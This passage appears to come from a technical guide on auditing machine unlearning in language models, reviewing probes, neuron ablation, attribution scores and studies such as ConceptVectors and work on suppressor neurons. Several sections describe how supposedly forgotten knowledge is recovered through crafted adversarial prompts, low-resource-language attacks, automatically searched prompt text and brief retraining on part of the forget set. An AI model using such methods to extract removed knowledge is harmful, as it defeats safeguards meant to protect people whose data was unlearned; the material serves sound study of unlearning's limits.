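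Rupa and Andy use the most controls. They collected texts that a model can recite, such as software licences, and wrote a paraphrase of each that it can't recite. They fit a linear probe on all the pairs but one, then tested it on the remaining pair. They also tested whether probes could separate two sets of paraphrases, neither of which the model had memorised. In the middle layers, these probes were right about 70% of the time on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B. An auditor who assumed a 50% baseline would have mistaken differences in wording for memorisation.

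After subtracting this background, they still found an average gap of 19 to 35 percentage points in three models. Some of this gap may not be due to memorisation either. The small model Pythia-70M had an average gap of 19 points with random weights, compared with 32 points after training, on the same texts. But the random network's gap vanished by the last layer, while the trained model's was still 24 points. When Rupa and Andy matched the vocabulary of the memorised and control texts, the probe's accuracy was only 59% to 73%.

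Rupa and Andy conclude that none of the existing unlearning methods they tried removes the trace. In the last layer of Pythia-70M, the probe scored 0.929 before unlearning and the same after gradient ascent, NPO and "I don't know" training, while RMU lowered it to 0.857. The test used seven memorised texts and seven controls, so these scores mean 13 and 12 correct out of 14. When they shuffled the labels and took the best of five layers, the top 5% of results began at 0.929. That threshold is too strict for a layer chosen in advance, but 14 texts are still too few to establish much.

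Rupa and Andy got stronger evidence from a small model built for the purpose. They trained it to imitate the outputs of a similar model that had never memorised the target strings. After this training, it almost entirely stopped reciting the strings, but the probe still scored 0.922 on it. The probe scored 0.661 on the imitated model, which is again the right baseline, rather than 0.5.

In one test, their own unlearning method reversed the probe's predictions, so that it got every text wrong. They therefore report the larger of accuracy and one minus accuracy. This measure detects traces that push accuracy below chance, but it also raises the score expected from guessing. A probe that guessed at random on seven cases would average 0.656.

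Even a reliable probe of this kind shows only that the model treats a text as familiar, not that it still holds the contents. The result also may not carry over to benchmarks like TOFU. When Rupa and Andy fine-tuned Pythia-70M on a secret string, a probe fitted to text memorised in pretraining scored 0.50 to 0.52 on the string at every layer, no better than guessing.

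## How are candidate neurons chosen and ablated?

Ablation can show whether a model uses the information in its hidden states, which neither the logit lens nor a trained probe can do. The auditor first has to choose which neurons to switch off, and even Mistral-7B, a fairly small open model, has 458,752 MLP neurons (14,336 in each of its 32 layers).

### Trying every neuron

The simplest approach is to ablate each neuron in turn and record

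effect = P(answer) before ablation − P(answer) after ablation

Neurons with a positive effect carry the fact, in the sense that they raise the probability of the right answer, while neurons with a negative effect suppress the fact by lowering that probability.

Suppose a model chooses between the right answer and a rival with a logit of 1. Two neurons add 3 and 2 to the right answer's logit, and nothing else affects it, so its logit is 5 and its probability is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e¹) ≈ 0.98. Ablating only the first neuron lowers the logit to 2 and the probability to 0.73, an effect of 0.25. Ablating only the second has an effect of 0.10. Ablating both lowers the probability to 0.27, an effect of 0.71, about twice the sum of the separate effects. When only one neuron is ablated, the other still makes the right answer more likely than the rival, so testing the neurons one at a time underestimates their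 combined effect.

Ablating each neuron in Mistral-7B separately, on ten wordings of one question, would take about 4.6 million runs, and the model has more than 100 billion pairs of neurons. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) note in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* that finding groups of neurons by ablating all possible combinations is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays efficient as the number of neurons grows. Researchers therefore usually shortlist neurons with a method that takes less compute and ablate only those.

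### Integrated gradients and "knowledge neurons"

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, used gradients to look for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT. A gradient gives the rate at which the answer's probability changes as a neuron's activation changes. If a is the neuron's normal activation and P′ is this gradient, their score is

score = a ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα

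The integral adds up the gradient as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. For a single neuron, the result equals P(a) − P(0), the effect of setting the neuron to zero. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with a sum of 20 terms. In the example above, this gives the first neuron a score of 0.24 instead of 0.25.

The method seems to make a second approximation. BERT has 36,864 MLP neurons, and scoring all of them for one fact with nine prompts took 13.3 seconds. That is too fast to compute 20 separate gradients per neuron, so the method presumably scales many neurons together. The scores would then divide a joint effect among those neurons, not measure each neuron's effect while the others keep their original activations.

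The facts came from PARAREL, a collection of fill-in-the-blank templates for relations such as "capital of". After filtering, 27,738 facts remained, with about nine wordings each. For each wording, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only neurons that recurred across most wordings of the fact, to exclude those that respond to grammar or to particular words. They adjusted the cut-off for each relation so that a fact had between two and five neurons on average, and the overall average was 4.1.

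Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29% of its original value, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose about the same number of neurons by activation alone, zeroing them lowered the probability by only 1.5%, so strong activation is a poor guide to what a neuron contributes.

Some drop was expected, because the selection score estimates the effect of zeroing. In a more independent check on web text, the chosen neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on sentences that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, and 0.019 on sentences that mentioned only the first. Later work disputes whether such neurons store the facts, but the experiment shows that a few neurons can noticeably affect an answer.

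### Activation times gradient

A cheaper score uses only the gradient at the neuron's normal activation. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, apply it to unlearned models:

A = h · dP/dh

where h is the activation and P the probability of the right answer. One backward pass through the network, the calculation that produces gradients, gives A for every neuron at every token. A positive A marks a possible carrier and a negative A a possible suppressor. Yang and colleagues use "neuron" more broadly than usual, for individual numbers inside attention blocks as well as MLPs.

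The score treats the gradient as constant all the way down to zero activation. With only two possible answers, the gradient of P with respect to a logit is P(1 − P), which is 0.018 at P = 0.98. The first neuron in the example therefore scores 3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05, although ablating it lowers the probability by 0.25. When the answer is nearly certain, a small drop in its logit barely changes the probability, but a large drop can change it substantially.

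Scoring the logit difference (the right answer's logit minus the rival's) would fix this in the example and give exactly 3. In a real network, the later layers also respond nonlinearly. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared gradient estimates with the effects measured by replacing activations with their values from an altered prompt, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error on factual prompts was 42% to 69% of the range of measured effects, compared with 15% to 22% on a simpler task about names.

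Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds. Adding a term for how fast the gradient changes corrects some of it, but for factual prompts on Llama 3.1 8B this lowered the error only from 53% to 50%. The correction changed little for MLP neurons measured after the nonlinear function φ, which they take as a sign that the simple estimate is already nearly linear there. Estimates for individual MLP neurons may therefore be more accurate than the results on factual prompts suggest.

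A gradient can also miss an effect almost completely. AtP* (2024), which presents a method for correcting such errors, shows that gradients often give false negatives when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token. A small change then has almost no effect on the head, but a large one could redirect it. A neuron that works through such a head might therefore never reach the shortlist.

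Measuring a few neurons exactly helps to correct the estimates for the others. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, allowed 256 measurements per layer. They used some to measure a sample of neurons with high, middling and low estimates, and used the sample's median error to adjust the estimates for all unmeasured neurons. They used the remaining measurements to check the largest estimates. For MLP neurons in Gemma 2 9B, this method's average error was 17% to 26% lower than that of using the same computing time only to check the largest estimates.

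### Reading a neuron's output vector

Another approach uses no gradients. If v is a neuron's output vector and w is the answer's row in the unembedding matrix, then, leaving normalisation aside, the neuron adds

activation × (w · v)

directly to the answer's logit. This is the logit lens applied to a single neuron. The product w · v depends only on the weights, so an auditor can also use it to find neurons that would promote the answer if they became active.

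*Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) scores each neuron by how much adding its output raises the answer's log-probability under the logit lens. In Llama-7B, this score picked out neurons in layers 17 to 31. A score based on the rise in probability picked out neurons only in layers 23 to 31, presumably because the answer's probability is still close to zero in earlier layers, where even a helpful neuron barely raises it.

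These scores measure only a neuron's direct contribution. In the Beats Music example, an early neuron that helps retrieve "Apple" at the company's name affects the answer through later attention heads, so its output vector may not resemble "Apple" at all. Like the logit lens, the scores can also be unreliable when unlearning has displaced the hidden states.

Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, use a criterion that takes even less compute. They run the forget set through the model once and keep the residual-stream coordinates whose values vary most across examples. This might find carriers, but it would miss a suppressor that responds equally to every forget-set question, because its value would hardly vary.

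The neurons chosen depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran two gradient-based methods on five models and six tasks. Only 16% of the neurons that either method chose for a task were chosen by both. The neurons also varied between examples of the same task. Those that recurred in at least half of the examples typically made up about 4% of the neurons chosen for any one example. A shortlist from one method and one prompt wording could therefore miss most of the relevant neurons.

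The group of ablated neurons may also need to be larger than four or five. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model matched verbs to their subjects. Grammar may be spread across more neurons than a single fact is, but an auditor should probably still try groups of several sizes.

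### What to put in the neuron's place

Ablation needs a replacement for the neuron's activation, and there are three common choices:

- Zero ablation sets it to 0, so the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream.
- Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over a reference set of prompts.
- Resampled ablation uses the neuron's activation on another prompt, drawn at random.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which replacing a neuron's activation can harm the model's answer. The replacement deletes information about the current prompt, and the auditor wants to measure the effect of this deletion. It may also insert false information, making the model treat the prompt as a different one or pushing later layers into states that never occurred in training. Setting the activation to zero carries this second risk because a neuron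 may always be somewhat active, and later layers may rely on that constant contribution.

To keep the second kind of harm small, Li and Janson searched for the constant that damages performance least. They tested it on GPT-2, using a task where the model must identify which of two people in a sentence received something. For the median attention head or MLP block, the best constant raised error only 11% as much as zero did, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a resampled value. Most of these components' apparent importance under the other methods therefore came from the replacement itself.

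The choice between zero and mean ablation probably matters less for a few neurons than for a whole block. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) found no significant difference between the two in an image model, where almost all of the loss in performance depended on which neurons the researchers removed. Li and Subramani repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Running both takes little extra work once the shortlist of neurons is ready, and a result that appears only under zero ablation is suspect.

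### Random neurons and unrelated facts

A drop in the answer's probability means little without a comparison, because removing any neurons takes away some of the network's capacity. The usual control is a random set with the same number of neurons from each layer:

excess effect = effect of the candidates − average effect of random sets

*Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons* (2024) tested models on questions that combine two facts, such as who chairs the manufacturer of a certain car. For questions that each model had answered correctly, the table gives the share it got wrong after either the neurons for both facts or an equal number of random neurons were zeroed.

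| Model | Neurons for the two facts | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77% | 9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92% | 4% |

On Llama 2, removing random neurons broke a quarter of the answers, so not all of the 64% is specific to the facts. Random sets are also a fairly weak control, since many of their neurons may be nearly inactive on a given prompt. A stricter control would remove neurons that are as active as the chosen ones, much like the activation-based comparison in the BERT experiment.

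The second control is to measure the effect on unrelated facts. If ablating a group of neurons makes the right answer less likely for Elvin Mammadov's birthplace and for everyone else's, the neurons may handle birthplaces in general, or the ablation may have damaged the model. Dai and colleagues tried to erase whole relations from BERT by zeroing the output vectors of 20 neurons, and measured perplexity, which rises as the right answers become less likely. When they targeted work locations, perplexity rose by 141% for that relation and 10% for others. When they targeted citizenship, it rose by 37% and 4%. An independent reimplementation of their method, *knowledge neurons*, gave broadly similar results when ablating neurons for individual facts, but with slightly more damage to unrelated facts.

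### Why ablating a carrier can show almost nothing

All of these experiments used models that still gave the right answers. In an unlearned model, the answer is already improbable, so removing a neuron that carries it can't lower the probability much further.

Suppose unlearning leaves the two carriers in the example untouched and adds a suppressor that contributes −6 to the right answer's logit. In a second model, the carriers now contribute nothing and there is no suppressor, so the fact is gone.

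| Model | Neuron ablated | Right answer's logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 5 | 0.98 |
| Original | First carrier | 2 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed | None | −1 | 0.12 |
| Suppressed | First carrier | −4 | 0.007 |
| Suppressed | Suppressor | 5 | 0.98 |
| Erased | None | 0 | 0.27 |
| Erased | Any of these neurons | 0 | 0.27 |

Ablating the first carrier lowers the probability by 0.25 in the original model but by only 0.11 in the suppressed one, although the neuron does the same thing in both. With a suppressor at −10, the probability would start at 0.0025, and no ablation could lower it by more than that. An auditor who measured only these drops would find almost none in the suppressed or the erased model, and couldn't tell the two apart. The starting probability wouldn't help, because it is lower in the suppressed model, which still has the fact.

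Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, encountered this floor in GPT-2, on the task about who received something. Earlier work had found two attention heads that lower the probability of the right name. When Zhang and Nanda tested components on prompts where that probability averaged 0.03, one of the heads lowered it by 0.022, too little to pass their threshold. On prompts where it averaged 0.0005, they could not detect either head from the change in probability, but they could still detect both from the logit difference.

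In the example, the logit difference also solves the problem, because ablating the first carrier lowers it by 3 in both the original and the suppressed model. But this assumes that the suppressor contributes −6 regardless of what the carriers add. If it instead subtracts 1.2 times whatever the carriers add, ablating the first carrier leaves 2 from the second carrier and −2.4 from the suppressor. The right answer's logit rises from −1 to −0.4 and its probability from 0.12 to 0.20, so an auditor looking only at the output would mistake the carrier for a suppressor.

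Gradient scores have a related problem. A neuron's score A can change after unlearning solely because the answer's probability changed, even if the neuron works as before. Before unlearning, the first carrier scores about 0.05. With the constant suppressor in place, P(1 − P) is 0.105, so the unchanged carrier scores 0.31, six times as much. If the answer's probability were 0.001, the carrier would score only 0.003.

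An auditor can avoid the floor effect by looking for a rise in the output rather than a fall, measuring the answer before the suppressor acts, or using the original model, where the answer is still probable, to find the neurons that carry the fact.

### Ablating suspected suppressors

Suspected suppressors include neurons with strongly negative scores and neurons whose contribution to the answer fell most between the original and the unlearned model. The auditor ablates them together and checks whether the answer returns. In the example, the answer's probability rises from 0.12 to 0.98 in the suppressed model, while the erased model has no stored answer to recover.

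The average used for mean ablation should come from prompts outside the forget set. If a suppressor contributes about −6 on every forget-set question, its average over those questions is also about −6, and replacing its activation with that average would leave the suppression in place. Alternatively, the auditor can give the neuron the activation it has in the original model on the same question, which also preserves any useful function it had before unlearning.

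A rise in the right answer's probability isn't enough to show that the fact remains. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that indiscriminate damage to a model can improve the right answer's relative position by lowering a confident wrong answer. If an ablation set both logits in the example to zero, the right answer's probability would rise from 0.12 to 0.5 even if no trace of the fact remained in the model. After ablation, the right answer should therefore be clearly more probable than it is in a retain-only model, and more probable than equally plausible wrong answers. Ablating random neurons shouldn't have the same effect.

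In a small experiment, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) trained networks to report which attributes an input has, then to stop reporting one. Where the internal codes for two attributes pointed in opposite directions, restoring a saved bias, a constant added to the output, brought detection back. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score caused false alarms on inputs that lacked the attribute. A repair hasn't recovered knowledge if it makes the model give an answer whether or not that answer is right.

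Failing to bring the answer back is weaker evidence than succeeding. If six neurons contributed −1 each, ablating one would raise the probability only from 0.12 to 0.27, the same result as in the erased model. The suppression could also be in the attention blocks, where an MLP-only search would miss it.

### Reading a middle layer after ablation

Suppose the carriers in the example are in layer 10 and the suppressor is in layer 20. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens at layer 15 gives the right answer a probability of 0.98, because the suppressor hasn't acted yet. Ablating the first carrier lowers this reading to 0.73, as the same ablation does to the original model's output. The reading is the same even if the suppressor responds to the carriers, because the suppressor comes after layer 15. In the erased model, the reading is 0.27 whatever the auditor ablates.

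Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers can use a model's internal quantities as the measure in such experiments. Measuring the lens reading before and after ablation shows which neurons the reading depends on, which an ordinary lens reading doesn't show. If ablating the neurons suspected of carrying the fact doesn't change the reading, the answer probably reaches that layer by another route, such as attention copying a word from the prompt.

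The test works only if there is a layer after the carriers and before the suppression. The lens must also be able to decode that layer, which is doubtful after RMU. If the answer's lens probability there is already near zero, ablation cannot lower it much, and the floor problem reappears at the middle layer. The auditor should try the test on the original model first, then measure both a logit difference and a probability in the unlearned model.

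### Following carriers from the original model

The auditor can also find the carriers in the original model, with the usual controls, and fix the list before looking at the unlearned model. The auditor then tests whether the same neurons still contribute to the answer, checking both the activation and the output vector because unlearning could have changed either. In the example, the carriers still contribute 3 and 2 in the suppressed model and 0 in the erased one.

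A more direct test copies a carrier neuron's contribution from the unlearned model into the original model on the same question. The original's probability stays at 0.98 if the neuron still works, and falls to 0.73, as under zero ablation, if it has stopped contributing. The floor effect doesn't interfere because the test measures the original model's output. However, that output is close to the ceiling of 1, so probability can understate a neuron's contribution. The second carrier adds 2 to the logit, but removing it lowers the probability by only 0.10. Measuring the logit difference avoids both problems.

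An intact neuron may not be specific to the fact. A neuron that promotes city names in general would work equally well in a retain-only model, so the auditor should check the same neurons there. This is possible on TOFU because the original and retain-only models start from the same pretrained network, so a given neuron probably plays a similar role in both. Neurons would not correspond in this way between two networks trained separately from scratch.

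The list also covers only the neurons that the original model normally used to recall the fact. If those neurons no longer work in the unlearned model, it could still recall the fact through a backup route like the ones Hochman and colleagues found. To look for such a route, the auditor would need to ablate the listed neurons in the original model and search again.

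## What has neuron-level work found in unlearned models?

The simplest way to follow a carrier neuron through unlearning is to compare its weights before and after. Hong, Yu and colleagues did this in *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024) for 285 neurons in two open 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo and the chat version of Llama 2. They released the neurons as the ConceptVectors benchmark and presented the work at a conference in November 2025 under the title *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*.

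### Finding neurons that stand for a concept

Each of the two models has 352,256 MLP neurons. Hong and colleagues applied the logit lens to each neuron's output vector to rank the words it promotes. They discarded 30% of the neurons in each layer based on their average score over the vocabulary, then had GPT-4 rate how clearly each remaining neuron's top tokens expressed a single concept. Finally, they checked the best-rated neurons by hand and kept those with a concrete, specific concept. In Llama 2, for example, neuron 10513 in layer 20 promotes "Harry", "Hog", "Ministry", "Herm" and "wand".

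A neuron could promote such words without much affecting the model's answers, so the researchers also ran a causal test. GPT-4 wrote ten questions about each concept. The researchers added random noise to the neuron's output vector and asked the questions again, together with questions about five other concepts. They kept a neuron only if the noise substantially changed the answers about its own concept and left the answers about the other concepts much the same. This removed 19% of the 130 candidates in Llama 2 and 27% of the 245 in OLMo.

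The benchmark covers only concepts that depend heavily on one neuron, a limitation Hong and colleagues acknowledge. It also tests concepts rather than individual facts. The neuron for Harry Potter promotes a whole vocabulary, so it could affect answers to questions about both the books' author and Harry's friends.

### How little unlearning changes these neurons

Hong and colleagues then used several methods to make the models unlearn each concept and measured what happened to its neuron. The table gives some of the results for Llama 2. "Shared top tokens" is the number of tokens in the neuron's top 200 both before and after unlearning, divided by the number in its top 200 at either time. The last two columns compare the model's answers with its answers before unlearning, using BLEU, a measure of how closely the wording of two texts agrees, so an unchanged model would score about 1.

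| Method | Shared top tokens | Cosine similarity of output vector | Answers about the concept | Answers about other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0.988 | 0.999 | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| NPO | 0.985 | 0.999 | 0.186 | 0.262 |
| MEMIT, "dummy" answer | 0.725 | 0.924 | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| MEMIT, entropy objective | 0.813 | 0.964 | 0.036 | 0.349 |
| Noise added to the neuron | 0.022 | 0.179 | 0.462 | 0.534 |

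After gradient difference, about one of the neuron's top 200 tokens had changed, although the model's answers were very different. Hong and colleagues also tried a version of NPO that trained only the matrices containing the output vectors, and the cosine similarity was still 0.999. They conclude that fine-tuning suppresses use of the knowledge without erasing it.

The weights show that the neuron would still promote Harry Potter words if it became active, so something about the concept is still stored. But their similarity to the original model's weights is only weak evidence that the unlearned model could retrieve it, because brief fine-tuning of any kind changes each vector very little, and small changes to hundreds of thousands of vectors can add up to a large change in the output.

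A model that gives the right answer in different words gets a low BLEU score, so an answer score of 0.131 doesn't mean that the model lost 87% of what it knew. Gradient difference also cut the score for other concepts to 0.235, so much of its effect wasn't specific to the concept.

### What happens when the neuron is damaged

The last row of the table comes from a baseline called Needle, which adds noise to the concept's output vector and then runs gradient ascent on that vector alone. It lowered the score for the concept to 0.462 in Llama 2 and 0.313 in OLMo, although it changed less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. Damaging the neuron of another randomly chosen concept left the score close to 1.

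This is good evidence that these neurons affect answers about their concepts. However, some of the effect was guaranteed, because Hong and colleagues had selected the neurons using the same questions. The damage also spread to other concepts, whose score in Llama 2 fell to 0.534, not far above the 0.462 for the concept itself. This is hard to reconcile with the random control, which also measured the effect of one concept's neuron on questions about another. The extra gradient ascent may explain the difference.

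The choice of noise may have contributed to the damage. Judging by the average distances that Hong and colleagues report for Llama 2, the noise vector was roughly five times as long as the vector it altered. The neuron therefore added a large random vector to the residual stream whenever it was active, which would not have happened with zero ablation.

The experiments with adversarial prompts are more convincing. For ten concepts, the researchers varied the strength of each method and then used such prompts to try to extract the forgotten knowledge. In Llama 2, Needle could keep the target concept's score under attack at or below 0.05 while scores for other concepts stayed between 0.7 and 0.8. With other methods that preserved other concepts equally well, the target concept's score under attack was more than 0.4 higher. In OLMo, the gap was just over 0.1. Attacks that succeed against the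 fine-tuned models therefore seem to rely on these neurons.

Hong and colleagues also measured how active the neurons were during the attacks, but the results are less clear. The table shows average activations in Llama 2 for questions about the ten concepts.

| Model | Plain question | First crafted attack | Second crafted attack | Attack in a low-resource language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.50 | 3.34 | 3.58 | 1.51 |
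| After gradient difference | 2.14 | 3.07 | 3.14 | 1.26 |
| After preference optimisation | 1.42 | 2.03 | 2.16 | 0.81 |

They interpret the higher activations as the way the attacks bypass unlearning. But the crafted prompts raised activations in the original model by about the same amount, so the rise isn't specific to unlearned models. After unlearning with gradient difference, the neurons were only 14% less active on plain questions than in the original model. Such a small drop probably can't account for most of the change in the answers, so other parts of the model must have contributed.

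### Restoring old parts of the model

A related study looked for those other parts. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, took ten concepts per model from ConceptVectors. They made the same two models unlearn them with gradient difference or direct preference optimisation, using passages from the models' pretraining data. They then restored one part of the original model at a time, over five neighbouring layers:

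- the activations of the MLP neurons, copied from the original model's run on the same question;
- the neurons' output vectors;
- the outputs of the attention blocks, again copied from the original's run.

If d is the mean squared difference between a model's logits and the original's, their recovery score is

1 − d(after restoration) / d(before restoration)

averaged over the next 30 tokens for ten questions per concept. A score of 0.8 means that restoration removed four-fifths of the squared difference.

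In the main experiment, restoring one part of the unlearned model could change activations in the rest. For instance, restoring attention in a middle layer could change the activations of MLP neurons in later layers. A stricter version of the experiment held the other two parts at their unlearned values.

| Restored part | Rest of the model responds | Other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors, any layers | Below 0.001 | Very small |
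| Attention outputs, best layers | Above 0.4 | About 0.08 (Llama 2), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| MLP activations, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| MLP activations and attention outputs | Above 0.9 | Not tested |

Restoring the output vectors had almost no effect, as one would expect if unlearning had barely changed them. Most of the change in the output came from changes in how strongly neurons in the last few layers fired.

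Lee and colleagues compare six earlier studies of the internals of unlearned models and class only this one as fully causal. They class ConceptVectors as partly causal because it uses intervention to locate the neurons but observation to evaluate the unlearned models.

The restoration experiment provides causal evidence about where unlearning changes the output, but much weaker evidence about whether the knowledge remains in the model. The restored activations come from a model that still encodes the concept, so they may already contain the answer. Kim and colleagues' retain-only model produced answers from copied states in this way, so such a model might also score highly on this test. Hong and colleagues could have checked this on a benchmark like TOFU.

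The suppression may also not start in the late neurons. Their activations depend on what earlier layers compute, so a change in a middle layer could alter them. The attention results suggest this happens, because restoring attention helped much more when the later MLP neurons were free to change. Hong and colleagues make the same observation but conclude that the final MLP activations play the main part.

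The recovery score also covers the whole vocabulary, not just the right answer, so if unlearning had changed the style of the model's replies, restoring the old style would raise the score even if no facts came back.

### "Spurious unlearning neurons"

If the neurons that carry a fact survive unlearning, something else must keep the answer out of the output. Yang and colleagues propose that unlearning creates neurons that suppress the answer, which they call spurious unlearning neurons. They looked for these neurons by comparing attribution scores before and after unlearning in the 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5.

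Their main dataset, FaithUn, has 664 questions about 200 celebrities, such as which country Donald Trump is from. The models already know these facts from pretraining, so they don't need fine-tuning before unlearning. The forget set is 5% of the questions, or about 33.

For each question, Yang and colleagues took each neuron's highest and lowest attribution scores A over all tokens, then computed two averages over the forget set:

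loss of support = average of (highest A before − highest A after)

growth of opposition = average of (lowest A before − lowest A after)

If unlearning erased a fact, the neurons that used to support the answer should show a large loss of support, whereas if it hid the fact, some neurons should show a large growth in opposition to the answer. Yang and colleagues ranked the neurons separately by loss of support and by growth in opposition, then added up the top values in each ranking. On Llama 3.2, opposition grew more than support fell for most of the unlearning methods they tested.

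After unlearning with gradient difference, support fell only in the last layers. The new opposition was mostly in the attention components that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. Yang and colleagues suggest that this opposition cuts the links between tokens through which knowledge would flow. An audit of MLP neurons alone would miss this kind of suppression.

But attribution scores can change even when the neurons stay the same. In the earlier example with two carriers, adding a suppressor made an unchanged carrier's score six times as large. Neurons that had always opposed the answer slightly would also look six times as strong.

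The two measures treat these changes differently because Yang and colleagues count negative values as zero. A carrier whose score rose shows no loss of support, while a neuron whose score became more negative counts in full as new opposition. A change of scale alone could therefore produce at least part of the reported pattern. Yang and colleagues found that gradient difference made both positive and negative scores stronger, often within the same layer. They interpret this as competition between the two kinds of neuron, but a change of scale would produce much the same result. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would help distinguish the two explanations.

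### The logit lens below chance

Yang and colleagues also ran a forced-choice test, using the logit lens to check at each layer whether the right answer had a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. By chance, it would have the higher probability half the time.

After unlearning with gradient difference, the lens favoured the right answer only about 20% of the time, particularly in layers 18 to 27. Even with a forget set of about 33 questions, this is too far below 50% to be chance, so the hidden states must still distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Yang and colleagues call this excessive unlearning and warn that it could help an attacker work out which facts the developer tried to remove.

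It isn't clear whether this information is left over from the original model. Gradient difference trains the model to make a particular answer less likely after a particular question, so this training may have added information about which answer to suppress.

### Retraining on a tenth of the forget set

Yang and colleagues tested whether the facts were still there by briefly retraining the unlearned models and checking whether other forgotten answers came back. In one test, they retrained the models on 10% of the forget set and measured performance on the rest. In another, they used 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and replies. For each model, they took the best result over several learning rates, averaged over three runs.

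They compared existing methods with their own, SSIUU, which adds to gradient difference a penalty on changes to neurons' negative attribution scores. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 as percentages. The FaithUn scores are accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and the TOFU scores measure word overlap with the right answers.

| Method | FaithUn, after 10% of forget set | FaithUn, after Alpaca | TOFU, before retraining | TOFU, after 10% of forget set |
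|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 33.3 | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 31.6 | 15.3 | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.6 | Model collapsed | Model collapsed |
| RMU | 52.6 | 14.3 | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 13.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 |

On FaithUn, recovery after gradient ascent was more than four times as high as after SSIUU. All the scores started at zero because Yang and colleagues left out questions that the unlearned model still answered correctly. But each question has three options, so a model that guessed at random after retraining would score about 33%. Only scores well above that are good evidence of recovery. None of the Llama scores after retraining on Alpaca is that high, but Qwen2.5 reached 64% after gradient ascent and the same retraining.

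There are also very few questions. Once the retraining questions and the correctly answered ones are removed, only about 20 to 30 of the original 33 can remain. A score of 68.42% would correspond to 13 right answers out of 19.

TOFU provides better evidence because a model can't guess most of the answers. The forget set was 1% of the benchmark, or 40 questions, so the retraining used about four. After retraining, the models unlearned with preference optimisation and RMU scored 87% and 88%, close to their 90% before unlearning. Four questions could hardly have taught them the other 36 answers, so they must have retained most of those answers. This also shows why low lens readings after RMU are weak evidence of erasure.

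The retraining results are consistent with the idea that some neurons suppress the answers, but they don't establish it. Yang and colleagues infer suppression from attribution and retraining, but don't ablate the neurons to see whether the answers return. SSIUU changes the training as a whole, so its greater resistance could have other causes.

Yang and colleagues also compared each model's attribution scores before and after retraining. The correlation was 0.73 for gradient ascent, 0.87 for NPO and 0.99 for SSIUU, which matches the order of their recovery scores. But gradient difference had about the same correlation as NPO and a recovery score of 48%, compared with NPO's 18%. They note that NPO's scores varied less, which may partly explain the difference. With so few methods compared, the relationship between attribution and recovery is tentative.

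### Old answers in attention heads

Components other than MLP neurons can also carry a fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) traced some recovered answers to attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention block.

One study used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.2 3B forget 50 targets, one at a time. It kept questions that the unlearned model refused to answer, then searched automatically for text that, when added to the prompt, made the model answer. This left 50 questions about 26 targets. Applying the logit lens to each attention head's output showed that some heads, mostly in the later layers, still promoted the old answer.

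Xie and colleagues then looked inside these heads with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a sum of simple parts. For a head with output matrix W and input x, the output is

W x = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢ

where each uᵢ is a fixed direction and λᵢ depends on the input. The directions play the part of an MLP neuron's output vector, and λᵢ that of its activation. They removed the directions that did most to raise the old answer's probability under the lens, and measured the effect on the model's output during the attack.

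| Directions removed from the selected heads | Probability of the old answer |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Top 5% | 35.1% |
| Top 10% | 29.0% |

Because this is an ablation in an unlearned model, it is more direct evidence than an attribution score. The attack also avoids the floor effect by making the answer probable again.

Much of the drop is unsurprising, though, because Xie and colleagues chose the directions that contributed most to the answer. They don't report the effect of removing the same number of random directions from these unlearned models. They also selected only questions where the attack had worked, so we can't tell from the results how often unlearning fails in this way. And if the automatic search used the right answer as its goal, the added text may have helped supply that answer.

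The same problem is more serious in the experiments on edited models, which make up most of the paper. After ROME edits to Llama 3 8B, zeroing the most prominent heads lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. But the prompts that brought back the old answer often contained it. One prompt, for example, includes a question about whether Joe Biden is the US president, followed by a sentence about who holds the office for the model to complete. The heads may simply have copied the name from the prompt. The experiment with added text is therefore more relevant to unlearning audits.

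### Networks whose knowledge is readable

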